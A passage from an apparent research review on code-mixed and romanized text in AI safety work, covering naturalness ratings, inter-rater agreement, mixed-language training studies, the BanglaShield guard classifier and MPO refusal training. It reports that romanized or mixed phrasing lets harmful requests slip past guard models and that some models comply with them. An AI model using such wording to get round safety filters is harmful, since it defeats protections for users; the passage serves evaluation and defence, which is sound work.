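| Apna suitcase ka code bhool gaya, kaise kholu? | No, standard Hindi needs "apne" | Yes, some would | Yes | Yes |
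| Apne suitcase ka code vismrit ho gaya, kaise kholu? | Yes | No, "vismrit" ("forgotten") is too formal | Yes | Yes |
| Apne suitcase ka code kaise badlu? ("How do I change my suitcase's code?") | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uske suitcase ka code nahi pata, kaise kholu? ("I don't know the code for his suitcase, how do I open it?") | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps not |

A reader who checked only naturalness would reject the third candidate and accept the last two. The last is the most dangerous for a safety dataset because it could add a mislabeled example to the training or test data.

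Naturalness and accuracy need separate scores. In the ratings that Winata, Anugraha and colleagues collected, French-English questions that kept English grammar averaged 1.09 out of 5 for naturalness but 4.89 for accuracy, and a combined score of about 3 would have hidden both results. Their naturalness scale still mixes in grammar and clarity, since a 5 requires perfect grammar and a 1 includes text whose meaning is unclear. Separate scores also aren't necessarily independent. The only Toba Batak rater's averages for naturalness and accuracy were within 0.01 of each other under all four instructions, so that person may have given most sentences the same score for both.

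### How well mixing metrics and models predict acceptability

*From Human Judgements to Predictive Models*, by Kodali, Goel and colleagues, presents Cline, the largest set of ratings for Hindi-English, which covers 16,642 sentences. The GCM toolkit generated 10,726 sentences from English-Hindi sentence pairs, and the other 5,916 came from Twitter. To find the tweets, the researchers searched for five mixed phrases, such as "hai but I", then used phrases from the results for further searches. Because most real tweets sound natural, the researchers also damaged some by deleting words, swapping words, or translating part of the sentence into another language and back.

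Three undergraduates rated each sentence from 1 to 5. All the raters were native Hindi speakers who had studied both languages at school. Their instructions were to ignore the spelling of romanized Hindi, so the ratings don't measure whether a spelling is realistic.

The mixing metrics barely correlated with these ratings. Among the generated sentences, the strongest correlation was −0.2, for the number of switch points, so sentences with more switches scored slightly lower. Among the tweets, every correlation was close to zero. A regression that combined CMI, switch points, burstiness, SyMCoM and sentence length explained less than 10% of the variation in either group, and CMI had no significant effect. The result for tweets is partly due to the study's design, because CMI doesn't detect swapped words. But the metrics did little better on the generated sentences, which had no swapped words.

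Models trained on the ratings did much better. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical error in rating points, with extra weight on large errors. Both language models received the Hindi words in Devanagari.

| Predictor | Generated sentences | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 with five examples | 1.09 | 1.71 |
| Small network given only length and mixing metrics | 0.97 | 1.42 |
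| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the ratings | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One human rater compared with another | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The researchers conclude that their trained models outperform the human baseline, but the comparison favours the models. A model predicts the average of three ratings, whereas the human baseline in the last row compares two single ratings, which are noisier. If raters' errors are independent and similar in size, a fourth person's rating would differ from the average of the other three by about 0.86 on the generated sentences and 0.78 on the tweets. By that estimate, Llama beats a single person on generated sentences but not on tweets. On romanized text, its error rises to 0.86 on generated sentences and 0.98 on tweets, so it no longer beats a single person on either.

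Llama also tended to rate bad sentences too highly, which is the worst error for a filter. The Hindi-English version had an error of 1.09 on English-Telugu, compared with 0.74 between human raters. ChatGPT-3.5 is out of date, and a current model may do better from a prompt alone. Still, a predictor like this is most useful for deciding which sentences people should read first.

### Verbs that are grammatical but unnatural

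Grammar checks can't replace naturalness ratings. In Hinglish, for example, combining an English verb with "karna" is grammatical, but "eat karna aasan hai" ("eating is easy") sounds odd, even though many other English verbs work well in the same sentence.

In *Do LLMs Model Human Linguistic Variation?*, Choudhary, Jindal and colleagues (2026) put 30 pairs of Hindi and English verbs into short Hindi sentences that were grammatical with either verb. They wrote the sentences in casual Latin spelling. Fourteen native Hindi speakers who were fluent in English then marked which version they preferred on a seven-point scale.

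| Pattern of preferences | Verb pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi verb preferred | 13 | "phaad" over "tear" |
| English verb preferred | 3 | "kiss" over "choom" |
| No clear preference | 12 | "change" and "badal" |
| Ratings in separate clusters | 2 | "imagine" and "soch" |

A generator that adds "karna" to any English verb would therefore produce many sentences that pass a grammar check but few people would write. These counts don't show how common the problem is, because two native speakers picked the 30 pairs to cover a range of cases. Each pair also received only about 23 ratings, so some of the 12 pairs with "no clear preference" may have a mild one.

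Choudhary and colleagues also tested whether seven language models assigned higher probability to the version people preferred. The models' F1 scores for sorting verbs into Hindi-preferred, English-preferred and mixable ranged from 0.20 to 0.33, compared with 0.27 for random guessing. A classifier trained on probabilities from Sarvam-1, an Indian model, reached 0.81 on the easier task of finding verbs for which people clearly preferred Hindi. That figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the best combination of inputs after comparing results. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not apply to a chat model asked for its opinion.

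### What similarity scores miss

Teams often check meaning with an automatic similarity score, as *CodeMixBench* did. Sharma and colleagues tested how well such scores reflect the quality of romanized text. They asked four models to put 142 English questions and answers into romanized Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, then used the BGE-M3 model to compare each romanized answer with the English one. One native speaker per language rated 24 answers.

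The native speakers gave GPT-5.5 an average of 10.73 out of 12 and Claude Opus 4.8 an average of 9.30, while the models' automatic similarity scores were almost equal, at 0.790 and 0.786. The researchers say that the automatic score understated the gap by a factor of 357, but they calculated this by dividing a difference on a 12-point scale by one on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. The averages also cover different answers. The similarity scores include all 142 answers in each language, whereas the researchers chose the 72 answers for the native speakers to rate mainly because they were suspected failures or responses to difficult prompts. If the researchers divided the 72 evenly among the models, each model had only 18, and the raters' personal taste could again explain some of the gap.

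The two scores also measure different things. The 12 points cover naturalness, grammar, word choice, register (the level of formality) and usability, but not whether the meaning was preserved. An answer can therefore deserve a high similarity score and a low human one.

Individual failures are much stronger evidence against relying on similarity. When Qwen3.5-35B returned the English text unchanged instead of romanized Telugu, it scored a perfect 1.000, while its genuine romanized Telugu averaged 0.67. Answers with whole paragraphs in native script scored between 0.80 and 0.84, and some answers that repeated the same words endlessly scored as high as 0.72.

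A program can catch all three failures by checking the script, the overlap with the English source and the amount of repetition. Failed items should stay in the results and count as failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.63 in Telugu when its 25 invalid answers counted as zero. Excluding them would raise its average to about 0.76 by the published counts, although the paper reports 0.82.

Similarity filters can also change how much mixing a dataset has. In Qwen's output, BGE-M3 scores correlated at 0.805 with the share of words that matched the English source. If this holds for other models, a filter that keeps only the most similar candidates will favour sentences with a lot of English and discard good ones with more Hindi.

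### A rating protocol

People still have to judge naturalness and meaning, and different people should judge each. Someone who has just read the English seed may find an awkward translation easier to understand and rate its naturalness too generously. For the bank's chatbot, the procedure could be as follows.

1. Take a random sample of constructed prompts from each method. Add real customer messages on similar topics as anchors, plus a few scrambled sentences to check that raters are paying attention.
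2. Shuffle them, remove any formatting that reveals their source, and don't tell raters which are real. Don't show them a model's scores either.
3. Have at least two customers, or people from the same communities, rate every item from 1 to 5 for "Would you or someone you know type this?" Ask about grammar separately if it matters.
4. Have another bilingual reader, who hasn't seen the seed, write in English what each constructed prompt asks for. Compare this back-translation with the seed, including who is affected and any conditions.
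5. Ask that reader, or someone else who knows the harm policy, to label the prompt without seeing the original label. A third person settles any differences.
6. Publish the scores for real and constructed prompts, the agreement between raters, and the number of prompts that failed each check.

The back-translation has to match the original exactly. For the speech dataset *CS-FLEURS* (2025), bilingual readers confirmed that each sentence was mixed and had the same "general meaning" as the original, then rated its fluency separately. Separating the checks is sensible, but "general meaning" is too loose for safety data, because a sentence that changed "my suitcase" to "his suitcase" might pass.

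The anchors show what a rating means. If real messages average 3.9, constructed prompts that average 3.8 are rated almost as highly. Raters don't always recognize real sentences, either. In *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, Sterner and Teufel (2025) paired each real sentence with a copy in which the language was changed next to a switch point, usually for one word. They then asked bilinguals which sentence a bilingual had produced. In 22 of 335 German-English pairs, all three raters chose the altered copy. Requiring perfect scores from constructed prompts would therefore hold them to a higher standard than real text.

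Sterner and Teufel prefer such comparisons to separate ratings because people use numerical scales differently. A team can make similar comparisons if bilingual writers have typed some of the seeds themselves. Raters see the writer's version beside the generated one and pick the one they think a person wrote. If they are right about half the time, they can't tell the two apart. These comparisons are useful for choosing between generators, while separate ratings are better for finding individual prompts to fix.

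Nearly all the real messages used as anchors will be harmless, because few real harmful ones are available, so the fairest comparison is with the harmless constructed prompts. Raters should still see some harmful constructed prompts, because a generator may write those more stiffly. The instructions should ask raters to judge the wording, even when they dislike the request.

### Calculating and reporting agreement

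Suppose two customers judge whether people they know would type each of 200 prompts.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 130 | 20 |
| First rater: no | 10 | 40 |

The two raters agree on 170 of 200 prompts, so the observed agreement is 0.85. The first rater says yes 75% of the time and the second 70%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60. Cohen's kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

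Kappa can be very low when nearly every prompt gets the same answer. Suppose two raters both said yes to 168 prompts, both said no to 2, and disagreed on the other 30, with each saying yes to 15 of them. They would agree 85% of the time, but chance agreement would be 84.4%, so kappa would be only about 0.04. This may be why some of Indi-RomCoM's kappas were exactly 0. A team should publish the table of counts along with kappa, so that readers can tell careless rating from a sample with little variety.

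Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so ratings on a scale need a different measure. Krippendorff's alpha can take the distance into account. Choudhary and colleagues report an alpha of 0.365 for their verb preferences. The Cline researchers used an intraclass correlation, which was 0.66 for the generated sentences and 0.75 for the tweets. These look much better, but they describe the reliability of an average of three ratings. The reliability of a single rating is

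r = R / [k − (k − 1)R]

where R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of raters. With R = 0.66 and k = 3, r is about 0.39, which is close to the result for verbs. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but both suggest that one person's opinion of a Hinglish sentence is a weak guide to what others will think. Averaging more ratings helps.

Teams should calculate agreement before they remove disputed items, because removing them inevitably raises agreement to some extent. The Cline researchers' correlations rose to 0.79 and 0.85 after they dropped the 13% of sentences with the most disagreement.

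### Disagreement that is worth keeping

That filter could also remove sentences that are natural in only one community. The researchers added up the differences between each pair of raters' scores and dropped any sentence with a total above 4. A sentence rated 5, 5 and 1 has a total of 8, so it would be dropped even though two people found it perfectly natural, while a sentence that everyone rated 3 would stay because its total is 0. They wanted consistent labels, which is reasonable for training a predictor, but a team that wants to represent all of a bank's customers needs another rule.

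Comparing naturalness ratings within each community helps explain why raters disagree. Suppose a prompt averages 4.6 among customers in Mumbai and 2.2 among those in Lucknow. If raters within each city mostly agree, the gap between the cities probably reflects differences in usage, and the team should keep the prompt and record where it is natural. Rejecting it for its overall average of 3.4 would remove data that sounds natural to customers in Mumbai. If scores vary as much within each city as between them, the prompt may be ambiguous or the raters may have understood the instructions differently, so the team should ask them to explain their scores.

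This takes more than two raters per community, because two people can easily share a personal habit. Age, schooling and confidence in English may matter as much as region. Even 14 raters were too few for Choudhary and colleagues to draw firm conclusions about age.

If readers disagree about what a prompt is requesting or how to label it, the team should rewrite or remove it. For example, one reader might think the prompt concerns the writer's own account while another thinks it concerns somebody else's. If they disagree because an expression has different meanings in different regions, the team can keep the prompt, provided it records each meaning and tests the expected behaviour for it.

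### Using unnatural prompts as stress tests

A prompt that nobody would normally write can still be useful in a test. Someone trying to get around a filter has no reason to sound natural, and may put a revealing word in an unexpected language on purpose. A harmful answer to such a prompt still shows a real weakness in the chatbot.

The prompt still has to pass the meaning and label checks. At least two bilingual readers should be able to say what it asks for without seeing the seed. Otherwise, a refusal or a confused answer may only show that the prompt was unintelligible, and a helpful answer may address a different, harmless request.

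Results for the unnatural prompts in the stress test belong in a separate group. If a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 8% of the natural prompts and 20% of the unnatural ones, an equal mixture would give 14%, which isn't the rate for either ordinary users or determined attackers. The 20% isn't an estimate of how often attackers succeed, because they can try many wordings and keep the one that works. The stress test also needs harmless prompts with equally odd wording, to show whether the chatbot is recognising harm or refusing anything that looks strange.

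## Using code-mixed augmentation to carry skills across languages

Besides preparing models for mixed messages, researchers use mixed text in training to help a model apply what it learned in one language, usually English, to another. For safety, this might let a team with thousands of labelled English requests build a guard model that also works in Hindi. However, there are few experiments, and most concern ordinary tasks such as sentiment analysis and translation. Of the 1,451 papers in Mazumder and Anil's October 2026 survey, 1,045 use single-language resources to improve performance on mixed text, and only 82 do the reverse.

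### How mixing might bring two languages together

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar lists. If a model is trained on English and Hindi only in separate sentences, "rain" and बारिश ("rain") rarely share a context. A sentence such as "Heavy बारिश flooded the road" puts the Hindi word where the English one would normally appear, so training should make their lists more similar, which researchers call alignment. A classifier trained to recognise English questions about the weather could then recognise Hindi ones too.

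This argument makes two claims: that mixing aligns the languages, and that alignment improves performance. The evidence for the first is much stronger.

### Swapping words with a dictionary during training

The best-known version of the method comes from Qin, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *CoSDA-ML*. It needs labelled English sentences and bilingual dictionaries, but no translated sentences. For each batch of training data, the program does the following:

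1. Select each sentence with probability α.
2. Within a selected sentence, select each word with probability β.
3. For each selected word, pick a language at random and substitute a dictionary translation, choosing at random if there are several.
4. Keep the original label, train on the result, and make new random choices for the next batch.

For example, "Will it rain in Delhi tomorrow?", labelled as a weather question, might become "Will it बारिश in Delhi mañana?" in one batch and "Will it rain in Delhi demain?" in another. The first version is ungrammatical because बारिश is a noun where a verb is needed. It is also ambiguous, since "mañana" can mean "morning" as well as "tomorrow". Qin and colleagues accept such errors as part of the method.

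They fine-tuned two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM, and tested them in languages for which they had given the models no labelled examples.

| Test | Model | Without swaps | With swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between two sentences, average of 15 languages | XLM | 72.4% | 75.3% |
| Same test, average of 15 languages | mBERT | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Same test, Hindi | mBERT | 60.0% | 65.5% |
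| Same test, Swahili | mBERT | 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Recognising what a user wants, Spanish | mBERT | 73.7% | 94.8% |
| Recognising what a user wants, Thai | mBERT | 28.2% | 76.8% |

These gains were large at the time, though they varied widely. The XLM comparison is the fairest because Qin and colleagues ran both versions with the same settings, but they took the mBERT baseline for the inference test from another paper. Every test sentence was in a single language, so the results don't show how the models would handle messages that mix languages.

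The evidence for alignment is a plot in which sentences with the same purpose in different languages overlap after training, but the plot doesn't show that alignment caused the gains. Varying the swaps clearly contributed. On a Thai task of labelling details such as dates and places, mBERT scored 10.6 without swaps, 28.1 with one fixed set of swaps and 37.3 with new swaps in every batch.

### Theory-based data and perplexity

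Pratapa and colleagues tested whether sentences generated under the Equivalence Constraint help a language model predict real mixed text. They measured this with perplexity:

Perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(w_i | w_1 … w_(i−1))]

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability the model assigned to each word given the words before it. A model that assigns every correct word a probability of 1/100 has a perplexity of 100, and lower perplexity is better.

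They trained a small neural network on English-Spanish tweets, presenting the types of data in different orders. They used only 5,000 real mixed tweets.

| Training data, in order | Perplexity on real mixed tweets |
|---|---|
| Single-language, real mixed | 1,041 |
| Single-language, generated | 1,618 |
| Single-language, generated, real mixed | 1,011 |
| Generated, single-language, real mixed | 986 |
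| Random splices, single-language, real mixed | 1,060 |

The best order reduced perplexity by about 5%, roughly as much as doubling the number of real tweets. Generated data could not replace real tweets, and it made almost no difference when there were 50,000 of them (a perplexity of 808 against 812). More generated data wasn't always better, as using up to ten sentences per translated pair instead of five raised perplexity from 986 to 1,019.

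Perplexity at switch points rose slightly, from 4,824 to 4,912, so the gain did not come from better predictions there. On a second, older set of tweets, switch-point perplexity fell. The random splices are an imperfect control for the linguistic rules because they joined fragments of unrelated tweets, which destroyed the meaning along with the grammar. Switching at random between a sentence and its own translation would test the rules more directly.

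### Real and constructed text in equal amounts

In *BERTologiCoMix*, Santy, Srinivasan and Choudhury (2021) compared three kinds of mixed text: sentences with substituted words, sentences generated under the Equivalence Constraint, and real posts. They trained mBERT to guess hidden words in 100,000 sentences of one kind, then fine-tuned it for 11 tests on Spanish-English or Hindi-English text. They concluded that real text was the most useful, but the averages below, calculated from their published scores, show only small differences.

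| Extra training text | All 11 tests | Without the inference test | Four Spanish-English tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Word substitution | 75.7 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| Grammatical rules | 75.0 | 77.0 | 79.6 |
| Real posts | 75.8 | 77.3 | 79.7 |

The low overall average for grammatical text comes from the inference test, where its score had a standard deviation of 6.5 points between runs. In the Hindi comparison, the real and constructed texts also differed in subject matter. The real Hindi-English text came from Twitter and online forums, while the constructed text came from a translation corpus. *Synthetic Data Generation and Joint Learning for Robust Code-Mixed Translation* (Kartik, Soni and colleagues, 2024) reports that this corpus contains talks, legal material and news. Real text may have helped because it resembled the social media posts in many such tests. For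 Spanish, both kinds came from tweets, and real text led by only 0.1 points. Real text is still the safer choice where a team has it, but this experiment is weak evidence that it is much better.

Santy and colleagues also plotted the model's representations and found that differently mixed versions of one sentence clustered more tightly after training on mixed text. Test scores barely moved despite this better alignment, possibly because there was too little training text. An earlier project, *GLUECoS* (2020), trained mBERT on far more mixed text, over 95% of it generated, and Santy and colleagues attribute its larger gains to using 3 million sentences.

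### Generated examples for sentiment analysis

Language models can write new labelled examples instead of altering old ones. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Code-Mixed Data Augmentation in Sentiment Analysis*, Zeng (2024) gave GPT-4 between 15 and 50 real posts and had it write thousands more with positive, negative or neutral labels. Zeng then trained XLM-T, a smaller model already trained on millions of tweets.

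| Training data | Spanish-English F1 | Malayalam-English F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real posts | 0.588 | 0.843 |
| GPT-4 posts | 0.544 | 0.595 |
| Real and GPT-4 posts | 0.603 | 0.763 |
| Real posts and randomly translated tweets | 0.563 | Not tested |

The generated posts improved performance slightly in Spanish-English but reduced it considerably in Malayalam-English. The 9.32% improvement in Zeng's abstract is a relative gain from a different setup. The relative gain for the Spanish-English result in the table is 2.6%.

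Zeng suggests that generated data helps when a model starts from a low score but adds little when the score is already high. Consistent with this, the weaker mBERT improved slightly in Malayalam-English. The training schedule may also matter. In Spanish-English, she reduced the generated data over five stages and finished with only real posts, much as Pratapa and colleagues finished with real tweets. In Malayalam-English, she trained on 15,000 generated and 3,452 real posts in a single stage, though she reports that a single stage worked better in preliminary trials.

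The poor result from the randomly translated tweets could be partly due to their subject and length rather than the quality of the mixing. They came from other collections and averaged 23 words, compared with 13 for the real posts and 15 for GPT-4's.

### Mixed text in pretraining and instruction tuning

The strongest test of alignment is *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), in which Rooryck, Cai and colleagues trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. In one version of the corpus, a language model had translated some of the words in a third of the text and about half the sentences in another third. The comparison models were trained on the same documents in their original languages. Each setup had eight models.

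They then took 997 sentences and checked whether the closest representation in another language belonged to the sentence's translation. Between English and Chinese, it did 5.5% of the time without mixing and 61.4% of the time when the models trained first on mixed words, then on mixed sentences, and finally on unmixed text. Words that had never appeared inside another language's sentences also moved closer to their translations, so the models had learned more than the inserted vocabulary. Replacing words with random foreign ones did not produce this alignment. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) also found that mixed training data improved the matching of English and Dutch translations.

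Alignment improved greatly, but performance improved only slightly. The average score on a set of language tasks rose from 46.36 to 46.72. Models that read the unmixed documents in random order scored 46.44, which was not statistically significantly different from 46.72. Also in random order, models that read mixed text scored 46.55 and models that read documents followed by full translations scored 46.56, so mixing had no advantage over full translation.

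*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found parallel text (passages alongside their translations) more useful for translation than code-switched text. Removing all bilingual documents from the training data cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the parallel text raised it to 20.2, while restoring only the code-switched text raised it to 12.4, even though there was several times as much of it. Part of the problem was that the model with only code-switched text restored often wrote in the wrong language. When asked to translate into German, it produced German 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the model with parallel text. Rooryck and colleagues caution that these code-switched documents don't match their own definitions of word-level and sentence-level mixing.

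Gupta and colleagues describe COMMIT, a 2024 method for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. COMMIT leaves the instruction in English and mixes languages in the content, as in "Summarise this message: Kal office band hai" ("The office is closed tomorrow"). Mazumder and Anil cite 2025 studies that report gains in Korean, Japanese and Indonesian from staged mixing, and gains in less-resourced languages without losses in English. But adapting a model to mixed text can have a drawback. In a 2026 study they describe, it brought mixed text closer to English in the model's representations but moved English and Hindi further apart.

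### Controls that would isolate mixing

A model trained on extra mixed data, such as "Will it rain in Delhi kal?" (where "kal" means "tomorrow"), may improve because it has had more training, seen more Hindi words or learned to cope with disrupted sentences. Each explanation needs its own comparison, with the number of words and training steps held equal.

| Possible cause of the gain | Control sentence |
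|---|---|
| More training | Will it rain in Delhi tomorrow? (the original again) |
| Hindi vocabulary | Kal chhutti hai ("Tomorrow is a holiday", an unrelated Hindi sentence with the same word) |
| Translation, without mixing | Will it rain in Delhi tomorrow? Kya kal Delhi mein barish hogi? |
| Disrupted wording | Will it rain in Delhi kursi? ("kursi" means "chair") |
| Spelling noise | Will it rain in Delhi tomorow? |

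If the mixed version beats all five, mixing itself is the most likely cause. Qin and colleagues included none of the last four comparisons. Rooryck and colleagues included the translation and random-word controls, so their work is more convincing on alignment. Spelling noise needs its own control because some teams add it deliberately. Kartik and colleagues trained a translation model on clean mixed sentences and on copies in which they altered 60% of the words, for example by dropping or swapping letters. Comparing this model only with one trained on clean, unmixed text would not show whether the mixing or the misspelling had helped.

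Even if mixing were shown to help, that wouldn't show how natural the text has to be. Mazumder and Anil found no controlled study relating the quality of generated text to the gain from training on it. They may have missed one, since a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, and they read in full only those they discuss in detail. Gupta and colleagues recommend a small filtered dataset over a large noisy one, citing a 2023 study in which the filtered set worked better. But filtering can also change the topics, sentence lengths and amount of mixing, so it doesn't isolate the effect of quality. A controlled test would start from the same seeds and make natural and unnatural versions with matching lengths, CMIs and switch points. It would then train several models on each set and test them all on real messages.

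### What this implies for refusals

The results are most relevant to guard models, since most of the models tested were also classifiers. A team could reasonably try replacing words in its labelled English requests with dictionary translations, but a mistranslated word is more likely to change whether a request is safe than what its topic is.

Better alignment between languages may help a chat model recognise that a mixed request means the same as an English one it would refuse, but it may also help the model answer the request. The small model in the Cohere Labs project often gave confused replies to mixed prompts. Better alignment could turn such replies into refusals, harmful answers or some of each, and neither perplexity nor a translation score would show which. A team would have to count confused replies, refusals and answers before and after the extra training, on both harmful and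 harmless mixed requests.

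## Training safety classifiers and refusals on constructed data

*BanglaShield* (October 2026) trained a guard model on native-script, mixed and romanized versions of the same Bangla requests, and measured how existing models handle them. It took 10,245 prompts from six public datasets and gave each prompt one of four labels. Safe prompts ask for nothing harmful. Offensive prompts insult or provoke without asking for harmful help, so a chatbot should still give a useful answer. Harmful prompts ask for help with lower-risk harms, and Severe prompts ask for help with higher-risk harms. A chatbot should refuse or redirect both.

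Software produced the other two forms of each prompt. For the romanized form, a translation model changed only the script. For the mixed form, a program translated the prompt into English (60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%), aligned the words, and replaced 35% to 50% of the aligned words with their translations. The remaining words stayed in Bangla script, so no set of prompts mixes romanized Bangla with English, which is how many people type.

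Nobody checked the converted prompts by hand. The creators state that the conversions preserve meaning, but one of their examples suggests otherwise. In the original, a customer asks how to request help from a seller. The mixed version replaces the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for", so the customer no longer asks for help. That prompt is still harmless, but the same kind of error in a harmful prompt could make it harmless and its label wrong.

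### How existing models handled the three forms

Six language models classified 2,049 test prompts in each form. In a separate test, the models responded to the 1,351 prompts that weren't labelled Safe, and other language models judged the responses. The table gives averages for the six models.

| Measure | Native script | Mixed | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts classified as Safe | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
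| Appropriate responses to unsafe prompts | 78.3% | 77.0% | 68.0% |
| Compliance with Harmful and Severe prompts | 35.8% | 36.6% | 34.0% |

Romanization reduced detection of unsafe prompts far more than mixing did, though its effect varied by model. Gemma 4 31B labeled 47.4% of unsafe prompts Safe in native script and 49.1% in romanized form, while Command A+ went from 49.2% to 87.8%. The small effect of mixing applies only to Bangla script with foreign words inserted. Losses were similar at every level of replacement, but nearly all the mixed prompts were heavily mixed, so the results don't show how models handle a sentence with one English word.

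The 47.0% also includes Offensive prompts, which make up 314 of the 1,351. A model that calls one of these Safe has misapplied the labels but may still respond correctly. It is more worrying that the models labelled 34.1% of Severe prompts, the most dangerous ones, Safe even in native script.

The existing guard models PolyGuard and IndicGuard did better in native script but lost their advantage on romanized text. PolyGuard missed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in native script and 60.4% in romanized text, and IndicGuard missed 30.3% and 62.9%.

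### Why compliance fell while responses got worse

Romanization lowered the share of appropriate responses by about ten percentage points, but harmful compliance also fell slightly. Both can fall because some replies, like the confused ones in the Cohere Labs project, are neither refusals nor harmful answers. For example, a model may misunderstand a harmful request and talk about something else, which is neither compliance nor an appropriate response.

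The average also hides opposite changes across models. Compliance rose in four models, from about 36% to 41% on average, but fell from 32.0% to 17.8% in Command A+ and from 39.8% to 21.9% in TigerLLM, a model specialised in Bangla. These two large drops pulled down the overall average.

On Offensive prompts, where a useful answer is appropriate, Command A+ responded appropriately 71.0% of the time in native script and 25.2% in romanized form. TigerLLM's rate fell from 75.8% to 32.8%. Neither model seems to have become more careful. The creators conclude that the models failed to understand the romanized text, which fits both results.

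The compliance figures are also less reliable. The two main judges agreed 81.9% of the time on whether a response was appropriate, but only 48.2% of the time on whether it complied. For Harmful and Severe prompts in native script, the appropriate-response and compliance rates add up to about 114%, so at least 14% of responses counted as both. The judges sometimes recorded compliance when a model had only redirected the user. By a stricter measure, 5% to 22% of responses gave material or direct help, depending on the model and form.

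Using a model's own classifications as a filter helped only a little. When the researchers counted a prompt as refused if the model had classified it as Harmful or Severe, average compliance fell by about five percentage points in each form. Filtering with PolyGuard reduced compliance from 35.8% to 19.6% in native script, but also blocked 62.1% of Offensive prompts that should have been answered.

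### Training on one form or all three

The creators then trained their own classifier, starting from MuRIL, a fairly small model for Indian languages. They trained one version on each of the three forms and another on all three together. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four labels, which gives rare labels the same weight as common ones.

| Test prompts | Trained on native script | Trained on mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
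|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

The version of MuRIL trained on native script lost more than half its score on romanized text, even though MuRIL's original training included pairs of native-script and transliterated text. A team therefore can't assume that a classifier trained on Devanagari will also work on romanized Hindi.

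Training on native-script text carried over much better to mixed text, and vice versa, probably because most words in both forms are in Bangla script. The researchers conclude that a stable classifier needs romanized data and at least one of the other forms. This is plausible, but they didn't train a version on only two forms. The version trained on all three also had three times as many training texts, which may account for some of its gain on romanized prompts, from 80.2 to 84.4.

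### What the classifier may have learned

These scores may overstate how well the classifier would work for real users, because the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts. The same software romanized both sets, so neither contains human spelling. Benton and colleagues describe a language identifier that did much worse on human spelling than on text from the converter that produced its training data.

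A classifier may also score well on this data by recognising where a prompt comes from. The creators assigned labels by rule from each source's existing categories, without rereading individual prompts. For example, every prompt in one source's mental health category is labelled Harmful, regardless of its content.

| Source | Test prompts | Most common label | Share with that label | Classifier's accuracy in native script |
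|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaSafe | 682 | Severe | 42% | 78.3% |
| Product reviews | 576 | Safe | 100% | 100% |
| XSafety | 520 | Harmful | 54% | 91.7% |
| BanglaSafe | 108 | Severe | 81% | 84.3% |
| IndicSafe | 100 | Safe | 34% | 93.0% |
| MultiJail | 63 | Severe | 54% | 79.4% |

Always guessing the most common label for a prompt's source would be right 63.4% of the time, while the best of the six language models was right 52.4% of the time.

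The Safe prompts are the biggest concern, because 576 of the 698 in the test set come from product reviews. A program sorted negative reviews into ten types of complaint by keyword and inserted each into a fixed customer-support question. A crude rule that labelled only these complaints as safe would catch all 1,351 unsafe prompts and wrongly flag 122 safe ones. The trained classifier's most impressive result, passing at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts as Safe in any form, is therefore weak evidence that it recognises harm.

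The classifier learned more than this rule. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged only about 17 of the 122 safe prompts from other sources, and on most sources it did much better than always guessing the most common label. The exception is BanglaSafe, a set of local Bangladeshi harms by Islam and colleagues, where the classifier's accuracy was 84.3% and labelling every prompt Severe would score 81.5%. The classifier's creators nevertheless present its accuracy there, compared with 9.0% for the language models, as evidence that it handles culturally grounded harms.

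The classifier's reliance on source cues is an inference, since none of the published experiments tests for it directly. Training on five sources and testing on the sixth would help settle the question, as would testing the classifier on everyday questions about medicine, money or the law typed by Bangla speakers.

The comparison with language models is also uneven. The models' instructions named the four labels without defining them, while the classifier learned the labelling rules from thousands of examples. That difference must explain some of the classifier's lead of more than 40 points in macro-F1.

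### Refusals from translated pairs

Besides labels, a chat model needs examples of how to respond. Developers often supply these as preference pairs, each with a request, a response to prefer and a response to avoid. For a harmful request, the preferred response is usually a refusal, and training makes the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer.

In *MPO*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) made such pairs by translation. They took 100 harmful English requests from a public dataset, had the model write its own refusals, and used the dataset's unsafe answers as the responses to avoid. They then used Google Translate to translate each request and both responses into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which gave 700 pairs including the English ones.

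Translation errors can mislead ordinary preference training, so MPO, short for Multilingual reward gaP Optimization, uses the model's behaviour in English as a guide. It calculates how strongly the model favours the refusal:

Reward gap = (log-probability of refusal / length of refusal) − (log-probability of harmful answer / length of harmful answer)

The main part of the training loss compares this gap in two languages:

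Loss = (β × gap in the other language − gap in English)²

Suppose the gap for one request is 1.6 in English and 0.1 in Bengali. With the scaling factor β set to 1, the loss is (0.1 − 1.6)², or 2.25. The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed, so training reduces the loss by widening the Bengali gap. Another term in the loss penalizes changes to the model's internal representations of English requests, to preserve its existing abilities.

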